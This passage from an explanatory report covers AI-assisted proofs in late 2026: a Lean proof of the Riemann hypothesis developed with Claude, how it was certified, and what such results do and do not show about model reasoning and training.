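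### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is another Millennium Prize Problem. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the usual estimate. The hypothesis states that all the zeros, apart from the known "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts gives a Lean proof of a weaker result, that no zero has real part above 7/8.

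On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean developed with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement of the hypothesis and the proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed full confidence that the proof is correct.

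The certification covers both the theorem's statement and its proof. Tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which guards against a valid proof of the wrong statement. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, notes that Sutherland's log showed some further full checks still running on 22 November.

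Human understanding is much further behind. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all the arguments. The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award him the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians are also still checking a separate 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

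The table gives the status of these results in early December 2026.

| Result | Evidence that it is correct | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third round | Grades from expert reviewers | Results on longer problems |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof; mathematicians believe it | A readable explanation |
| 372 families of results | Lean proofs for about 42% | Correctness of many of the others |
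| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof accepted by several checkers; statement certified | A readable explanation; the Clay prize |

### What the new mathematics shows

The results are strong evidence of the third ability. The training data could not have contained a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none was known, so repeating a remembered solution cannot explain the result, even if every method in it turns out to have a precedent. A new proof can come largely from known ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

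They are weaker evidence of the second ability. A proof of 17 million lines is long, but outsiders do not know how long the tasks in Claude's training were. These systems can also divide a proof into parts and use Lean to find mistakes as they work. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, a model had to write the whole list of moves without such checks. Solving a long problem with these tools does not show that the network could apply one rule a million times without them.

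Proving new results in mathematics doesn't directly test whether a model can handle changed problems. A model that proves a famous theorem could still wrongly subtract the small kiwis, although there is no reason to expect it. Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of ability in other work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

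None of these results isolates the effect of step-by-step training or expert feedback. OpenAI says it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since 28 August, but does not say what rewards it used or whether experts marked any steps. Model size, computation, tools and human direction may all have contributed. First Proof gives a rough idea of how much the surrounding software matters. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra with other models, solved two more problems than Astra alone, at about 52 times the cost.

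Alpöge's account does not separate these causes either. He worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering it towards promising approaches, and has not published a procedure that others could repeat with a different model. First Proof plans a fourth round for January 2027, but it compares finished systems that differ in many ways, so even a perfect score would not show which part of a system's training was responsible.
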